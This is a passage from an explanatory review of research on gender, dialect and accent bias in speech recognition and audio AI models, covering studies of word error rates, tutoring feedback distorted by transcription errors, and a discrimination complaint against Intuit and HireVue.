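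### Four varieties of American English

The direction of the gap can also differ among speakers of the same language. In *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues (2024) collected 13 hours of podcasts in standard American English, African American English, Chicano English (a variety from Mexican American communities) and Spanglish, which mixes English and Spanish. They ran eight freely available recognisers on the podcasts, then on samples from the CORAAL interviews and European Parliament speeches. The gaps for Whisper's medium-sized English model are typical in direction.

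| Speech | WER, women | WER, men |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts, standard American English | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| Podcasts, African American English | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| Podcasts, Chicano English | 27.5% | 44.7% |
| Podcasts, Spanglish | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| CORAAL interviews | 15.2% | 20.3% |
| European Parliament speeches | 10.2% | 10.0% |

All eight recognisers did better on men than women in standard American English, but better on women in the other three varieties. Harris and colleagues conclude that men who speak a minority dialect may face the greatest risk of a faulty transcript. Research on other kinds of AI has more often found that systems perform worst for women of color.

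The size of these gaps is much less certain than their direction. Each minority dialect had only nine or ten speakers, and some recognisers made extreme errors that distort the averages. Whisper's smallest English model repeated "yeah" more than 30 times in one transcript, and its WER for men speaking Spanglish was 171%. Annotators also found switching between language varieties in 87% of the women's podcasts in African American English and in none of the men's. Harris and colleagues report that women who did not switch still had far fewer errors than the men, but that comparison relies on even fewer speakers.

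The CORAAL sample is a better guide for African American English, with 404 clips of men and 396 of women. All eight recognisers also did better on women in this sample, by 5 to 11 points. For the Whisper model in the table, the gap was 5 points, compared with 19 on the podcasts. There is no similar second sample for Chicano English or Spanglish.

### Nineteen languages

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, ran Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on 19 languages. Two of their collections, Common Voice and Fleurs, contain people reading aloud. The third, VoxPopuli, contains European Parliament speeches in 11 of the languages. They stated each gap relative to the men's error rate:

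100 × (WER for women − WER for men) / WER for men

A result of 10 means that women have 10% more errors than men.

Whether women or men had fewer errors depended on the language, the collection and sometimes the model. Averaged over languages, women had about one more error per hundred words than men on Common Voice, about one fewer on Fleurs and almost the same number on VoxPopuli. Some individual languages had gaps of several points, in favour of women in some cases and men in others. The gaps were widest in Common Voice, even though its speakers read from a text. They were smaller in VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches, and mostly consistent between the two models. Spontaneous speech therefore does not always widen the gap, although parliamentary speeches are much more formal than telephone calls.

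The researchers looked for a cause in the recordings and mostly did not find one. Pitch differed between women and men as expected, but none of the factors tested (pitch, loudness, speaking rate and the kinds of words people used) consistently predicted the gaps.

Attanasio and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to guess a speaker's gender from Whisper's internal vectors. Across the 19 languages in Common Voice, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of −0.65 with the gap, meaning that women tended to do better relative to men in languages where the vectors separated the genders more clearly. This gives little reason to expect that their suggestion of removing gender information from the vectors might reduce disparities, since women did relatively worse where the vectors held less of it. With 19 data points and no experiment, the correlation does not establish a cause in either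 direction.

Common Voice also lets speakers choose "other" as their gender, and Attanasio and colleagues compared these speakers with men in five languages. SeamlessM4T made 39% more errors for them than for men in English and 53% more in Catalan. Whisper made 37% more in German but showed no difference in English. The samples ranged from 8 to 86 recordings, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. There is almost no other evidence on people who identify as neither women nor men.

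### Why the direction changes

Speaking style explains part of the disagreement. Men's informal pronunciation and hesitations cause more recognition errors in telephone calls and interviews, and matter less when everyone carefully reads the same text. But read speech has produced gaps in both directions, so the tests must also differ in other ways.

Tatman favoured training data as the explanation for the gap. Men account for about 69% of the speech in TIMIT, a widely used collection, and Google does not publish what it trained YouTube's recogniser on. Such an imbalance may well make some systems less accurate for women, and Attanasio and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute gender gaps to it. But the imbalance alone does not determine which gender a recogniser does better on. Feng and colleagues trained theirs on 1,678 men and 1,185 women, and it still did better on women overall.

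Faulty recordings can make a speech recognition system look biased. Attanasio and colleagues noticed that some of the Spanish clips in Fleurs contained almost no speech, and that most of these were labelled "female". They removed the clips before scoring. Leaving them in would have made Spanish-speaking women appear harder to recognise.

The mix of speakers also matters. In 2026 Ginjala and colleagues reported error rates by gender for the same recognisers on two collections of read English. On Common Voice, no recogniser's rates for women and men differed by more than a factor of 1.12. On Fair-Speech, the smaller Qwen3-ASR model's rates differed by a factor of 2.4. Ginjala and colleagues think Fair-Speech's controlled prompts expose effects of the voice that Common Voice's varied sentences hide. Race is at least as likely an explanation, because the men in Fair-Speech are much more likely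 than the women to be Black.

Small samples are probably the most common reason for contradictory results. When Feng and colleagues had Dutch children read aloud, WER was about 5 points lower for girls than for boys in two regions but 11 points higher in a third, in the south, where they had recorded nine girls and eleven boys. A few unclear readers could have caused this reversal, which is otherwise hard to explain. Common Voice had only 13 women speaking Slovak, one of the languages in which Attanasio and colleagues found a large advantage for men.

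### The claim that recognition is worse for women

The claim is older than Tatman's work. Diagnostic Imaging's *Gender affects speech recognition accuracy rates* describes a test in which five male and five female radiology residents dictated to a commercial recogniser, which made more errors for the women. Biometric Update's *Gender equality in speech recognition inherently challenging* reports a stronger claim from Delip Rao, a founder of a speech recognition company, that women's voices are inherently harder to recognise because of their higher pitch and the way common software represents sound.

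There is some evidence that high pitch causes errors. Dubois and colleagues found slightly more errors for higher voices in the TED talks after accounting for gender. Tatman cites Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010) as finding both a similar effect of pitch and better recognition of women. Other features of women's speech must therefore be able to outweigh any disadvantage from pitch. The many results in women's favour are hard to reconcile with an inherent barrier to recognising their speech.

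Researchers still repeat the claim, sometimes with little evidence. Roll and Graham, in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), cite only Tatman's paper to show that systems perform better on male voices, though they add that the effects can be complex. Liang and Wassink, in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), write that Harris and colleagues found the worst performance for women who speak minority dialects, but Harris and colleagues found the reverse.

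Some recognisers have done worse on women in particular tests, including YouTube's on a list of difficult words. In English conversation and interviews, and in Dutch and French telephone calls, recognisers have usually made more errors on men, and the gap is widest for men who speak African American English or another minority dialect. For read speech, neither gender has consistently had more errors. Tatman warned that unequal accuracy could become discrimination if employers used speech analysis in hiring, but these tests measured only transcription accuracy, so they do not show whether either gender was disadvantaged as a result.

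## Tests of speech recognisers released from 2021 to 2026

The five-company test used recognisers from 2019. Newer ones make far fewer errors for Black speakers and others, but most still do worse for Black speakers than for white speakers. Whether the gap has narrowed depends partly on how researchers measure it and which groups they compare.

### Nine recognisers on the same sentences

In April 2026, Ginjala and colleagues published a test of nine freely available recognisers on about 26,000 Fair-Speech recordings. One of them, Wav2Vec2, has no language model and converts sound directly into letters. Three are Whisper models, whose decoders learned language only from transcripts. The other five use a large language model as the decoder.

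| Recogniser | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | WER, Asian speakers | Highest group ÷ lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 41.6% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 4.6% | 4.0 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 3.8% | 3.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 3.3% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
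| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.5 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 2.5 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 2.3 |

All nine recognisers had a higher WER for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. Even so, the best recogniser made about 80% fewer errors on Black speakers' speech than Wav2Vec2 did.

Whisper large-v3 had the most similar WERs for Black and white speakers. It was the only one of the nine recognisers whose 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped (9.6% to 10.8% for Black speakers and 8.2% to 10.6% for white speakers). The rates are close partly because WER fell by 8 points for Black speakers between the small and large Whisper models, but by only 1 point for white speakers. They are also close because Whisper large-v3 did poorly on white speakers, with a WER more than three times that of the larger Qwen3 model.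 It did similarly poorly on speakers aged 46 to 65 (11.4%, against 2.8% for Qwen3), so the same recordings may be responsible for both results.

As in the five-company test, the intervals are probably too narrow, because the team treated recordings of the same person as independent. But a gap as large as Qwen3's is unlikely to come from chance alone. The objection about recording quality also applies, since people recorded themselves on mobile devices.

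### Whether language-model decoders widen the gap

The last column of the table shows the ratio Ginjala and colleagues used to judge fairness, which is the WER of the worst-served group divided by that of the best-served group. It was 3.1 to 4.0 for the Whisper models and 2.3 to 3.7 for the models that use a large language model as the decoder. They concluded that these decoders do not widen racial gaps, despite having learned mostly from standard written English.

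However, Asian speakers were often the best-served group, and comparing Black speakers with white speakers gives a different result. The ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates was 1.1 to 1.8 for the Whisper models and 1.3 to 3.7 for the language-model decoders. The average difference was 3.8 points for Whisper and 5.7 for the language-model decoders. Black speakers did not generally get worse transcripts from the newer designs, but white speakers gained more from them.

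Ginjala and colleagues think that the encoder affects fairness more than the size of the language model does, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the decoder from that of the training data. The decoders might also have done little harm in this test because everyone read the same sentences, so a decoder that favours standard grammar had no African American grammar to "correct". Testing whether decoders make such corrections would require conversational speech.

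A larger model can also be worse for a particular group. On Common Voice, WER for speakers with Indian accents was 13.2% with Whisper medium and 19.0% with Whisper large-v3. About half of the larger model's errors were extra words, some of them in repeated phrases. It transcribed a sentence about an unpopular police officer as "the 1st day of the 1st day of" over and over. The confidence interval for its WER runs from 9% to 44%, which suggests that a small number of very inaccurate transcripts raised the average. None of the five language-model decoders inserted more than about three extra words per hundred on the same recordings.

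Poor sound can make such failures more likely for some accents than others. When the team inserted silence equal to a quarter of each clip's length, Whisper small's WER roughly quadrupled for African accents and barely changed for Canadian ones. The sample had only 51 clips with African accents, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### Accents across 16 systems

To look for a trend over a longer period, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English, nearly all of it read aloud. In each dataset, they measured the gap in WER between the accent with the highest average WER and a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British. The average gap across the 16 systems ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little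 Prince*.

The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one, the system that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers British and Irish accents, the gap grew with each of the last four releases and ended at about its average for the whole period.

Some newer systems did far worse than older ones. On one list of short English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's 2023 system MMS had a WER 65 percentage points higher than a 2022 version of Whisper. Meta had designed MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, not to transcribe English as well as possible. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, released in 2025, transcribed one Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", although the 2022 Whisper had transcribed it correctly.

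Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. In the developers' own reports on these systems, only 12 of the 61 evaluations on English datasets addressed a range of accents at all. A developer would therefore notice if a new model got worse at mainstream American English, but might not notice if it got worse at other accents. Targeted retraining can help, but developers may not repeat it for their next model. Their explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

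The study could easily have missed a moderate decline in the gap, because with only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap must be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant. The systems also come from eight developers with different aims. MMS made more errors than Whisper, but it is not a later version of Whisper, so the difference does not show that any one developer's product got worse.

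The gaps are larger than a typical speaker would experience because they are based on the worst-served accent in each dataset. Some comparisons are also uneven, since the Irish speakers were all men and half of the southern English speakers were women. A member of the research team made the only American recording of spontaneous speech. Most speakers had learned English as a second language, and none of the datasets was designed to test African American English. Google's Chirp 3 was the only system that was clearly a commercial service. The results are a good reason not to assume that a newer recogniser is better for every accent, but they are weak evidence of whether the gap between Black and white Americans has changed.

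### Assistants that answer speech directly

Some newer voice assistants use speech-to-speech models, which take in speech and produce a spoken reply without a separate recogniser. Without a transcript, WER cannot measure how well such a model understands people. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) instead tested whether two closed models could answer comprehension questions about 120 spoken sentences. A speech synthesiser read each sentence in 24 voices and four speaking styles.

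| Accent | Correct answers, gpt-realtime-2 (OpenAI) | Correct answers, gemini-3.1-flash-live (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models gave almost twice as many wrong answers for Mandarin-accented voices as for General American ones. Shamsaie and Modarressi note that this ratio of 1.9 matches the racial gap in commercial recognisers. The match is probably a coincidence, since the first ratio compares wrong answers to questions across accents and the second compares transcription errors across racial groups.

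These are differences in what a user would get from the assistant, so they are closer to a practical harm than a difference in WER. But all the voices came from one Google synthesiser, with only six voices per accent. OpenAI's model also showed a gap, so the problem is not limited to a Google model processing Google's synthetic speech, though both models could have made errors on the same artificial sounds. Shamsaie and Modarressi found that gaps on the synthetic voices tracked gaps on real recordings, but they checked this only for openly available models. None of the voices represented African American English.

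Changing only the voice also changed the replies, by about a fifth as much as changing the sentence did, after subtracting random variation. This measure includes the pitch, loudness and speed of the reply as well as its words, so part of the change could be a harmless adjustment of tone.

### Pruning a recogniser to make it cheaper

Customers may not get the model that researchers tested, because developers often shrink models to make them cheaper to run. One method, pruning, removes parts of the network. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, joined Whisper's large encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, retrained the connecting network after each cut and tested the result on Fair-Speech.

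| Speakers | WER, all 32 layers | WER, 2 layers removed | WER, 8 layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 31.7% |
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| Everyone | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |

Removing two layers slightly lowered the overall WER but raised it for Black speakers, the only group with a significant increase. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have thought the smaller model was better. Removing eight layers nearly tripled the difference in WER between Black and white speakers, from 6.6 to 19.3 points.

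The hidden increase after the first cut is only 0.9 points and comes from a single training run, so another run might not reproduce it. No hidden increase occurred with Whisper's two smaller encoders, or for any accent on Common Voice, because overall WER rose immediately in those tests. The full system was also a weak recogniser, with an overall WER of 21.6% on Fair-Speech, compared with 7.8% for Whisper large-v3 in the nine-model test. A better-trained system might respond differently to pruning. The widening after eight layers are cut is much larger, but few developers would release a model with an overall WER of 38%.

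Kolluri and colleagues also tried a low-compute form of further training that adjusts a small number of added weights. It lowered the unpruned model's overall WER to 17.7% and reduced WER for every group. But the ratio of Black speakers' WER to Asian speakers' WER rose from 2.0 to 2.2, because Asian speakers' WER fell by a larger proportion.

### African American pronunciation inside the models

Two studies have examined how recognisers handle consonant cluster reduction, such as "tes" for "test". In one of them, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) ran a version of Wav2Vec2 on 34 hours of CORAAL interviews from Washington, DC, recorded in 1968 and 1969. A reduced cluster raised WER by about 3 points, and pronouncing "-ing" as "-in" raised it by 3 to 4. Other researchers had measured a WER of 53% for the same type of model on CORAAL, so these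 two features account for only a small part of its errors.

Dropping a consonant leaves a shorter word, which is easier to confuse with others. "Tes" is one sound away from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten". Without a separate language model, confusions with such similar-sounding words made up 7.9% of the errors on the words that Mojarad and Tang studied. Adding a language model lowered that share to 3.3% and reduced the total number of errors on these words by about a third.

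This benefit is probably exaggerated, because the language model's training text included transcripts of the same interviews it was helping to recognise. A language model trained on standard English might help less, and the earlier results on habitual "be" suggest that it could sometimes make recognition worse.

In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested whether an encoder retains information about a consonant that the speaker dropped. They took words ending in "nt" or "nd", such as "want" and "hand", that speakers had pronounced without the last sound. They trained a small classifier to tell from the encoder's vectors for the remaining "n" which of the two endings the word should have. When tested on fully pronounced words from other speakers, the classifier was right about 94% to 95% of the time at the best layers of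 both models.

The encoders therefore keep information about the dropped consonant. Some of it may come from a trace of the "t" or "d" in how people pronounce the "n". Some may come from the rest of the sentence, which the encoder also processes, or from the classifier learning to recognise particular words, since the same words could occur in training and testing. In each case, the encoder often has enough information to identify the word. Errors on such words may therefore arise later, when the decoder chooses the text, but the study did not examine Whisper's decoder or check which words the models transcribed correctly.

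### How the method of an audit changes its result

Ordinary scoring choices can hide a gap between groups or change which company's recogniser looks best. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. In October 2023, they used six commercial services to transcribe interviews with 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and 216 people without it.

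Researchers differ in how much they clean up transcripts before scoring them. Some delete only punctuation, while others also delete "um", broken-off words and repetitions. On speakers with aphasia, OpenAI's Whisper had a significantly lower WER than Amazon's service after minimal clean-up, but a significantly higher one after extensive clean-up. Mei and colleagues recommend reporting results for several clean-up methods and asking the speakers which they prefer. All six people with aphasia who answered that question chose the most heavily edited transcript, although they saw a use for word-for-word transcripts in speech therapy.

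The same issue affects research on African American English. OpenAI based Whisper's clean-up program on the steps in the five-company test, and Ginjala and colleagues used that program for all nine recognisers. Sharing a method makes results easier to compare, but any dialect feature the method removes will be missing from all the results.

Averages over broad groups can also hide large differences within them. The word error rate was 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia. A single figure for Black speakers likewise hides the difference between Rochester and Princeville.

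Mei and colleagues also warn against relying on WER alone, because it counts invented text as just a few extra words. They confirmed that 56 Whisper transcripts contained phrases nobody had said, 53 of them from people with aphasia. They found no such transcripts from the other five services.

### The missing retest of the five companies

No one has published a retest of current recognisers from all five companies on African American English. The closest is the 2022 test by Scott and colleagues, which left out Microsoft and used a handful of speakers reading word lists. The aphasia study included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Across its six services, WER was 4.9 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers after adjustment for aphasia, age, education, pauses and background noise. But the interviews come with no information about dialect, and Google has since released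 two newer versions of the model tested.

*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, a 2025 review, describes machine-learning research on the subject as mostly concerned with quantifying disparities. The companies themselves have apparently said little. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares AI incidents with corporate disclosures, lists the 2020 finding as one that the five companies disclosed "neither before nor after" its publication.

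As a result, error rates from 2019 still circulate as if they were current. Shamsaie and Modarressi, for example, write in the present tense that recognition errs nearly twice as often for Black speakers. That may still be true of some commercial services, but nobody has published the evidence. CORAAL is public, so a retest would be fairly easy, but newer recognisers may also have trained on its recordings. That would make them look more accurate than they are for other speakers of the dialect.

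## Tutors and job applicants scored from their speech

Some programs score people using automatic transcripts of their speech. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) describes companies that use software to transcribe job interviews and score the answers on clarity, keywords or sentiment, and schools that use voice software for oral reading tests. The clearest measurements of how recognition errors affect scores come from a system that gives feedback on mathematics tutors' work. The evidence on hiring consists of a disputed legal complaint and several recent experiments.

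### Transcripts of mathematics tutors

*It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) studies a non-profit service that tutors ninth-grade students in American schools with mostly low-income pupils. Groups of two to five students sit in a classroom while the tutor, typically a recent college graduate, teaches them online. The service records the sessions and transcribes them with Whisper. A classifier then labels the tutor's "talk moves", things teachers say to make students explain their reasoning or respond to one another.

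Coaches review the recordings alongside charts of how often each tutor uses these moves. The tutors do not see the automated feedback, and the service does not use it to evaluate them. The quotation in the study's title comes from a Black teacher explaining why Black teachers leave the profession, not from someone the software had assessed.

The team matched utterances from Black and white tutors by the tutor's pronouns, graduation year (a stand-in for age), utterance length and background noise level, much as the five-company test had matched interview excerpts. This left 12,572 utterances averaging under four seconds, half from 18 Black tutors and half from 16 white tutors. Matching on noise answers part of the objection to the 2020 test, although the tutors' microphones and internet connections could still have differed in other ways.

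WER was 48% for Black tutors and 39% for white tutors. Because Whisper's repeated words can inflate WER, the team relied mainly on the match error rate, which adds the inserted words to the bottom of the fraction:

MER = (S + D + I) / (N + I)

If a tutor says "yes" and Whisper outputs "yes yes yes yes", the word error rate is 300% but the match error rate is 75%. The match error rate was 31% for Black tutors and 24% for white tutors, a difference that remained statistically reliable after the team accounted for multiple utterances from the same tutor.

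As in the 2020 test, a gap remained on identical short phrases. The team cut these phrases out of the recordings so that the rest of the sentence could not help the software recognize them, and the match error rate was 46% for Black tutors and 41% for white tutors. Also as in the 2020 test, the Black speakers' wording was slightly easier for GPT-2 to predict. The team did not count features of African American English, so the study cannot show how much of the gap is due to dialect.

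### Talk moves lost in transcription

Trained coders had already labelled many of the utterances by reading human transcripts. "Can you give an example of an ordered pair?" counts as pressing for accuracy, and "Why could I argue that the slope should be increasing?" counts as pressing for reasoning. The classifier assigns each utterance one of six such moves or none. The team ran it on 7,292 matched utterances from 13 Black and 13 white tutors, first using human transcripts and then Whisper's.

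| Measure | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's F1 score, human transcripts | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Classifier's F1 score, Whisper transcripts | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Utterances with a talk move, according to human coders | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Utterances with a talk move, classifier on human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Utterances with a talk move, classifier on Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

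The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. Machine transcripts lowered the score by 0.15 for Black tutors and 0.10 for white tutors.

The last three rows show how this affected the feedback. The coders found more talk moves in the Black tutors' speech, and the classifier mostly reproduced that lead when it had accurate transcripts. With Whisper's transcripts, the classifier found 21% fewer moves for Black tutors and 11% fewer for white tutors, so the lead almost disappeared. A coach who looked only at the charts would have thought the two groups used these moves about equally often.

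Missing words are a likely cause, since Whisper dropped more words from the Black tutors' speech. If it reduced "can you give an example of an ordered pair" to "an ordered pair", for example, the classifier would no longer have a question to recognise.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. With only 26 tutors, even the lead that the human coders found could be due to chance (p = 0.09). After adjustment for pronouns and for repeated utterances by the same tutors, the odds that the classifier found a talk move were 1.56 times as high for Black tutors with human transcripts and 1.31 times as high with Whisper's. The second ratio is not statistically distinguishable from 1, but the lead may have shrunk rather than vanished.

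The same problem affects the accuracy result. With Whisper's transcripts, the odds of a wrong label were 1.50 times as high for Black tutors, a significant difference. With human transcripts, they were 1.31 times as high, which was not significant. Ezema and colleagues conclude that the bias came from the transcripts, but they did not test whether the two ratios differed. Their conclusion is still the most plausible, because the tutors with more transcription errors also had the larger fall in F1.

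A few dozen examples can noticeably change the F1 scores, because the scores weight all seven categories equally and three of the talk moves each made up less than 1% of the labelled utterances. The team also classified each utterance without its context. Classifiers that use the surrounding conversation are more accurate and might recover some of the lost moves.

The measurements come from real tutoring sessions and use the same recogniser as the working service. They show that the feedback was distorted, but not how this affected the tutors, because nobody compared the coaching that Black and white tutors received. Ezema and colleagues expect the harm to be limited because coaches use the charts only to help tutors improve. They recommend telling coaches about the unequal accuracy, and warn that the same errors would matter much more if an employer based decisions on the scores.

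### Retraining the recogniser or the classifier

The team tried to repair each component. It first fine-tuned Whisper on about 8,000 utterances from Black tutors and as many from white tutors. On the utterances with talk-move labels, WER fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors, which reduced the gap from 12 points to 7. Whisper no longer dropped significantly more words for Black tutors than for white tutors, but the overall match error rate did not improve reliably more for Black tutors.

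After fine-tuning, the classifier's F1 score on the new transcripts rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for Black tutors, passing the score for white tutors, which stayed at 0.54. But the odds of a wrong label were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors, down from 1.50, and the remaining difference was at the edge of statistical significance.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that utterances without a talk move are usually the easiest to classify. If Black tutors use more talk moves, more of their utterances are harder to classify, even with perfect transcripts. This would also explain why the odds of an error were somewhat higher for them when the classifier was given human transcripts.

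The fine-tuned model might do less well on new tutors. The team kept the test utterances out of the training data but does not mention excluding other utterances by the same people, so Whisper may have adapted to their voices. The team also does not report whether the Black tutors' lead in talk moves returned after fine-tuning, which would matter most to a coach.

For the other repair, the team left Whisper unchanged and retrained the classifier on both human and Whisper transcripts to help it handle transcription errors. On Whisper's transcripts, its F1 score rose from 0.51 to 0.52 for Black tutors but fell from 0.54 to 0.51 for white tutors. The scores ended up nearly equal, mostly because the classifier became worse for white tutors. A service that reported only the gap between groups could present this as a success. Improving the transcripts makes more sense, since a classifier cannot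 reliably recover words missing from its input.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The tutoring service used automated scores to help people improve at their jobs. In a case filed in March 2025, a woman alleges that she was denied a promotion partly because of an automated interview. The case is against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, which sells online interviews in which applicants record answers to preset questions. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado branch, the legal group Public Justice and the law firm Eisenberg & Baum filed it on her behalf (Public Justice, 2025).

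ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) identifies the woman as D.K., who is Pawnee and Deaf and speaks English with a deaf accent. According to the complaint, she had worked for Intuit during every tax season since late 2019, received a bonus each year and spent three seasons in a lead role on a team of about 400 people. In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied to become a seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview.

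D.K. asked for a person to caption the interviewer's recorded questions. Intuit allegedly replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she found no such option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. An email the next month advised her to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening".

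The complaint also describes how speech recognition could have lowered her score. HireVue's software can transcribe an applicant's answers, use a language model to interpret the transcript and score the result against the skills required for the job. The complaint cites research in which recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It cites the five-company test and Wassink's study of speakers in Washington State to argue that recognisers do worse on nonwhite speakers.

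This part of the case is an inference. The complaint contains neither a transcript of D.K.'s interview nor her score, and alleges only that she "likely" received a lower one. The racial argument is weaker than the one about deafness, because the Indigenous speakers in Wassink's study belonged to the Yakama Nation and their results may not apply to D.K., who is Pawnee. Her deaf accent would also probably cause most of the errors.

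The complaint also describes an earlier episode, for which the evidence is more direct. During D.K.'s first year at Intuit, other software gave her a low score for how closely she followed a script on customer calls. She and her manager concluded that it was failing to recognise her words. According to the complaint, Intuit did not correct the measure, but moved her from phone calls to written chat. If this account is accurate, speech recognition errors led to a change in her duties. It has not been tested in court either, but it rests on what D.K. and her manager observed, not on research about other people.

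Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told the trade news site HR Dive that the complaint relies on a mistaken assumption because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." An Intuit spokesperson called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right that no program scored the interview, biased automatic scoring cannot explain the rejection, though a person might still have read a faulty transcript. The feedback email's return address and generic wording led D.K. to believe that HireVue's software generated it, but a human resources department could also send a generic email. In her account, published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she refers to "the people interpreting the HireVue results", which suggests that she thinks people were involved as well.

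The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to provide reasonable accommodations to job applicants, so the allegation about captions could succeed regardless of how the answers were scored, even if Friedman is right. The same law restricts selection tests that screen out disabled people. The racial claim relies on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a racial group, even unintentionally. The complaint also invokes Colorado's anti-discrimination law, and accuses HireVue of both discriminating and aiding Intuit's discrimination.

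The ACLU filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), not with a court. By then, the EEOC had withdrawn its guidance on AI and workplace discrimination, following executive orders by President Trump. A law firm cited by HR Dive says the underlying laws still apply, and that employers can be responsible for discrimination caused by a tool they bought from another company.

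No ruling or settlement had become public by early December 2026, and Public Justice's case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, lists no outcome. The EEOC keeps such charges confidential, so it may have taken steps that are not public. The case illustrates how misrecognised speech could keep someone from being promoted, but it has not yet been proven that this happened.

### Different scores for the same script

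In November 2026 the news site GeekWire reported on a University of Washington study of AI models that score interviews and tests. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script.

In the tutoring system, the classifier received only text, so a tutor's accent could affect the result only by causing transcription errors. Newer audio language models process the recording directly, so they might give an applicant's answer a lower score because of the accent even when they recognise every word correctly. *The Model Hears You*, by He, Qi and colleagues, points out that such models keep information that a transcript would discard, such as intonation, and could misuse cues to the speaker's identity.

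Training a model on more Nigerian speech could help it recognise the words, but would not necessarily stop it from associating a Nigerian accent with a weaker candidate. The extra training might even help it identify the accent.

Using the same script rules out differences in what people said, but the model might still have misrecognised more words in some accents. Researchers could test this by giving the model a correct transcript with each recording. If the scores still differed, misrecognised words would be an unlikely explanation.

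The purpose of the score also matters. An examiner in a spoken English test has a reason to mark down speech that listeners struggle to understand, although an accent alone does not make speech unclear. For most other jobs and tests, an answer should not lose points for the speaker's accent.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of accent varies greatly with the model and the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' answers shifted with the speaker's accent in several tasks. In a check using 24 speakers with a range of first languages, the average shift was 8.25 on the paper's scale when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed candidates, the lowest of any task. The models ranked similarly by bias on a second collection of accents, so the differences between them are probably not due to the choice of voices.

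This result is hard to compare with the University of Washington study because a shift in the answers is not the same as a lower score. But it suggests that the size of accent bias in one task does not reliably predict its size in another. Even a small average shift could matter in hiring if many applicants score close to the cut-off.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used an AI judge to rate the quality of three models' replies to speech in six accents. LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness was 0.59 points higher for southern British voices than for Eastern European ones, while the largest gap for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14 points. When the judge instead picked the best and worst replies from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The models were almost uniformly polite, and 88% of comparisons for respectfulness were ties. If users with some accents do get worse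 advice, they may have no way of noticing.

Some audio models understand different accents about equally well. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model answered between 78.75% and 80.5% of spoken English test questions correctly, whether the voice was American, British or Indian, female or male. Reversing the order of the answer options mattered more, lowering accuracy by 1 to 5.25 points. Shamsaie and Modarressi found larger gaps between accents in their comprehension test. A model that understands accents equally well may still score their speakers differently, because answering a question correctly does not require judging the person who asked it.

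### Stereotypes about a speaker's gender

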